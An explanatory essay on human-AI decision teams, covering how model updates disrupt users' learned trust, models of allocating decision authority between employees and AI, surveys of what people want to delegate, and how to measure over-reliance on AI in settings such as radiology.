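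Suppose a clinician sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. Her old AI system is right about all the elderly patients and wrong about 50 of the others. She checks its answers only for the others and corrects 40 of the 50 mistakes, so the team is right 990 times. A new system makes only 20 mistakes, all about elderly patients, whose answers she still does not check. The team is now right 980 times, ten fewer than before, although the system alone has improved from 950 to 980. The team used to be right about 40 more patients than the system alone and now has no advantage over it, even though neither her role nor the system's has changed.

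Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the example, the new system is right about 930 of the 950 patients the old one was right about, so C is 97.9%. If its 20 mistakes had all been among the 50 the old system made, C would be 100%. The doctor would then have corrected 16 of them, her usual four in five, and the team would have been right about 996 patients.

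The team got worse despite a compatibility score of 97.9%. The score counts every lost case equally, but the harm comes from cases the user has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues also define a "local" version of compatibility that covers only the cases a particular user trusts, but a developer with thousands of users can seldom know which cases each one trusts.

One experiment tested the effect of updating an AI in a game where people judged whether 150 objects were defective. Accepting the AI's verdict earned four cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead get the correct answer, which earned nothing. After 75 objects, some players' AI was updated, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. These players did better after the update if it introduced no new kinds of mistake. If it introduced new kinds, they did worse than players whose AI stayed at 80%.

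Updating an AI can lower a player's earnings if it changes which objects the AI gets wrong. A player who knows exactly which objects the old AI gets wrong earns $3.20 per 100 objects. If the new AI's 15 mistakes all fall among the objects for which she accepts its verdict, she earns $0.20 per 100 until she notices the change. Accepting every verdict from the new AI would earn her $1.00.

Performance settled again once players had adjusted, so the harm came partly from having to relearn. But relearning was easy in the game because players saw the result after every object and the mistakes followed a simple pattern, such as "blue squares". It could be harder for a doctor, who may wait weeks to find out whether a patient came back.

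### Updates to language models

Language models also lose some right answers when they improve. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each such loss a "negative flip". The share of old right answers that an update loses is 1 − C. Sheng and Lu examined five updates to small open models, which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. Of the problems they counted in one programming set, each old version had solved at most 125, and each update lost at least 10 of those, or at least 8%. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and today's may lose fewer.

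Going back to the old version can be even more disruptive than updating. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old version's correct judgements about search results, while switching back lost 21.8% of the newer version's.

People rely on some model behaviour that they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compares successive models and finds that large drops in how well they meet a requirement are almost twice as common when the user's instructions leave that requirement out. After one update to GPT-4o, for example, the model was 48% less likely on average to produce text that was easy to skim. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that companies often update deployed models without telling users, who may therefore not know that anything has changed.

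Even people who know about an update can misjudge it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. The researchers warned them that updates could make the agent worse. After each round of corrections, most of them saw the old and new versions side by side and chose one. When the update was harmful overall, people kept the old version in only 42% of cases if they saw both versions on the board they had just corrected, compared with 72.7% if the researchers picked a board that highlighted the difference.

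The researchers could find such a board because they had a scoring rule and could run both versions on every board. A hospital could do something similar with past cases whose outcomes it knows, and show its doctors the cases where the two versions differ.

### Who should decide if effort matters

An organisation may have its own reasons to change who makes a decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate. In this version, an organisation has to pick one of several projects and gives the final decision to either an employee or an AI. One project is best for the organisation and another is the employee's favourite. Some of the rest are so bad that picking at random would be worse than doing nothing.

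The organisation gets 1 from its best project and α from the employee's favourite. The employee gets b from the favourite and βb from the organisation's best project. Neither α nor β can exceed 1, and higher values mean the organisation's and the employee's interests are closer.

The AI finds out which project is which with probability E, at no further cost, and then backs the organisation's best project. The employee finds out with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. Everybody knows E. Whoever lacks the final decision reports what they have found, and the decision-maker follows that report if they have found nothing themselves. The organisation's average payoff is then:

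Employee decides: αe + (1 − e)E

AI decides: E + (1 − E)αe

If the employee's effort, e, were the same whoever decided, letting the AI decide would never be worse, because the AI picks the organisation's best project whenever both know the answer. The only reason to let the employee decide is that the employee works less when the AI decides, since that work then matters only if the AI has found nothing.

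For example, suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.5 and b is 0.8, and effort e reduces the employee's payoff by e²/2. The employee's best choice is then e = 0.8 − 0.4E if they have the final decision and e = 0.8 − 0.8E if they don't. The table gives the organisation's payoff as a percentage of the best possible.

| AI finds the answer | Employee finds it when deciding | Payoff if employee decides | Employee finds it when AI decides | Payoff if AI decides |
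|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 72.0 | 80% | 72.0 |
| 20% | 72% | 70.4 | 64% | 66.1 |
| 40% | 64% | 72.0 | 48% | 65.9 |
| 60% | 56% | 76.8 | 32% | 71.5 |
| 80% | 48% | 84.8 | 16% | 82.9 |
| 90% | 44% | 90.0 | 8% | 90.7 |

With an AI that finds the answer 60% or 80% of the time, the employee is less likely than the AI to know the answer, but the organisation still does better if the employee decides. The AI should take over only when it finds the answer more than 87.5% of the time. (The working paper also gives a shortcut condition that would always favour the AI with this cost of effort, but the shortcut turns the ratio of the two effort levels upside down.)

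The table also shows why an organisation might prefer a less reliable AI. An AI that finds the answer 20% of the time lowers the payoff from 72 to 70.4 even if the employee decides, because the employee counts on it as a backup and works less. If this were the best AI available, the organisation would be better off without one. Athey and colleagues call an AI "unreliable" if it makes the final decision but the organisation deliberately makes it perform worse than it could. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the employee dislikes so much that the employee works harder to avoid them.

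### How well the assumptions hold

A deliberately weaker AI leads people to put in more effort only if they know it is weaker, and the evidence suggests that they often would not know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied less on a failing model only after they saw the right answers. In the last trials without such feedback, models still changed people's minds 89% of the time when people had started out unsure and 44% of the time when they had started out confident. *CRiDiT* (2026) also reports that people's trust hardly changed when an AI became less reliable.

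Feedback does not always help either. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which people learned whether an AI had been right and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. The average revision was too small, but 67.3% of the ratings did not change, and those that did changed by nearly the right amount. An unchanged rating may hide a small change of mind, and looking only at the ratings that changed makes people seem more responsive than they are. Still, if an organisation weakened its AI to keep people alert, the AI might make more mistakes long before people put in more effort.

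The basic model also assumes that the AI either gives the right answer or reports nothing. But a language model can give a fluent wrong answer when it should have given none. Someone has to check its answers, so when the AI decides, a drop in human effort does more harm than the basic model implies.

A third assumption is that the organisation can influence effort only by choosing who makes the decisions and which AI to use. In practice, it could also pay people for the AI mistakes they catch, or audit their work. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey says that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs. A hospital that could reward careful checking directly would have less reason to turn down a better AI.

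It is also unclear how strongly effort responds to AI. The Polish endoscopists' lower detection rate without AI fits the model, but the physicians took longer to plan treatment with GPT-4, which is evidence against it. Neither study varied who had the final decision. A direct test would give everyone the same AI, tell a random half that their own answer is final and the rest that the AI's answer is final, and record how long they work and what evidence they open.

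Sometimes withholding AI advice may keep people engaged better than lowering its quality. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that experts who received advice on every question accepted less of it over time, even when their first answer was wrong. Their acceptance held up better when the AI sometimes declined to advise. The study measured openness to advice rather than effort. It also shows that effective authority can drift back towards people, which is not always an improvement.

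### Which decisions people want to keep

Some people keep a decision simply because they want to. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks, from booking travel to coping with distress, and each person rated nine of them, one from each of nine areas of life. Separate questions asked how much of the task the AI should do (execution), how much the person would need to work with it (involvement) and how far the AI should take the lead (leadership).

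People wanted the AI to do "a lot" or all of the task in 41% of responses, and none of it in 16%. Their answers depended heavily on the task. In 25% of responses about communication, they wanted the AI to do the whole task. For mental health and emotional support, that figure was 10%, and in another 32% of responses they wanted the AI to do none of it.

People who wanted the AI to lead also wanted it to do more of the work. But after the researchers adjusted for other answers, people who thought a task needed close collaboration did not want the AI to do any less of it. People can therefore want to hand over work and still stay involved, which a single scale from "human" to "automated" would not show.

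The researchers also asked people to describe how the AI should do the task. Some would hand over the work but keep a decision for themselves. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. The researchers describe this "bounded autonomy" as a recurring preference, but people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or decide in only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers (about 190).

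The real share could be higher, because the question was about how the AI should work and people may have taken their final say for granted. The survey had no rating question about final authority, so it measures execution, involvement and leadership much better than it measures who decides. The tasks were also hypothetical, so people might want something different after using a real agent.

Among the reasons people gave, trust in the AI had the strongest link with wanting it to do more, so people may let it do more as they come to trust it. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted the AI to do slightly less, and that preference might last because a more accurate AI would not remove the worry. These are correlations from a single survey, and researchers would have to follow the same people for years to see whether their preferences change.

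Habit may also preserve a division of authority that people would no longer choose. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, found that people settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five sessions, even though they kept bringing new tasks. If people settle just as quickly on which decisions to leave to the AI, they may still be following a judgement they made about a much weaker model.

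### When the rule stays and the influence moves

A rule can keep a decision with a person more firmly than preference or habit can, but it fixes only formal authority. In the model by Athey and colleagues, effective authority can still shift to the AI. Suppose a law requires the employee in the table to make the final decision. If the AI finds the answer 40% of the time, the employee's own findings determine 64% of the choices and the AI's determine 14%. If the AI finds it 90% of the time, the figures are 44% and 50%, because the employee works less and accepts the AI's report whenever their own search fails.

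The organisation's payoff rises from 72 to 90 over the same range. The shift becomes a failure when the person can no longer catch the mistakes the rule was meant to catch. Zheng and colleagues warn that organisations may then hold people responsible for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. They add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved joint performance, so providing them does not make a person's approval meaningful.

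An AI can influence the same formal decision in different ways. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists classified mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and could revise their answer after seeing an AI's. They changed the classification in 216 readings. In 79 of these, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which they could then judge for themselves. In another 70, they said they had trusted the AI over their own first judgement. Exact agreement with experts barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%.

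### What an observer would have to measure

Take again the radiologist who alters fewer of the program's findings each year. Suppose that she rightly overrules the AI on 60 of 1,000 scans in one year and on only 15 of 1,000 two years later, and never overrules it wrongly. Two very different changes could explain the drop:

| Per 1,000 scans | First year | Later, if the AI improved | Later, if she checks less |
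|---|---|---|---|
| AI mistakes | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Mistakes she corrects | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Share corrected | 75% | 75% | 19% |
| Mistakes that remain | 20 | 5 | 65 |

To measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) does, an observer needs to know the person's own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, the suggestion itself, the final decision and, eventually, the right answer.

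First answers also reveal a loss of skill that records of disagreement would miss. A radiologist who has become worse at reading scans may make the same mistakes as the AI in her first answers, so she would see no reason to overrule it. Asking for a first answer on every scan would take time, but a hospital could ask for one on a random sample of scans.

An observer can also test the AI's influence in cases where two treatments are equally good. The AI would recommend treatment A in a random half of these cases and treatment B in the other half. If doctors chose A in 90% of cases where the AI recommended it and in 20% of cases where it recommended B, the recommendation would have raised the share choosing A by 70 percentage points. If the AI had no influence, the two figures would be about the same. The observer could do this without harming patients or asking doctors to record an answer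 before they see the recommendation.

The record should also include the date of every change to the model, the default settings, or the rule that determines which cases a person sees. Without those dates, an observer could mistake a change in the software for a change in the person.
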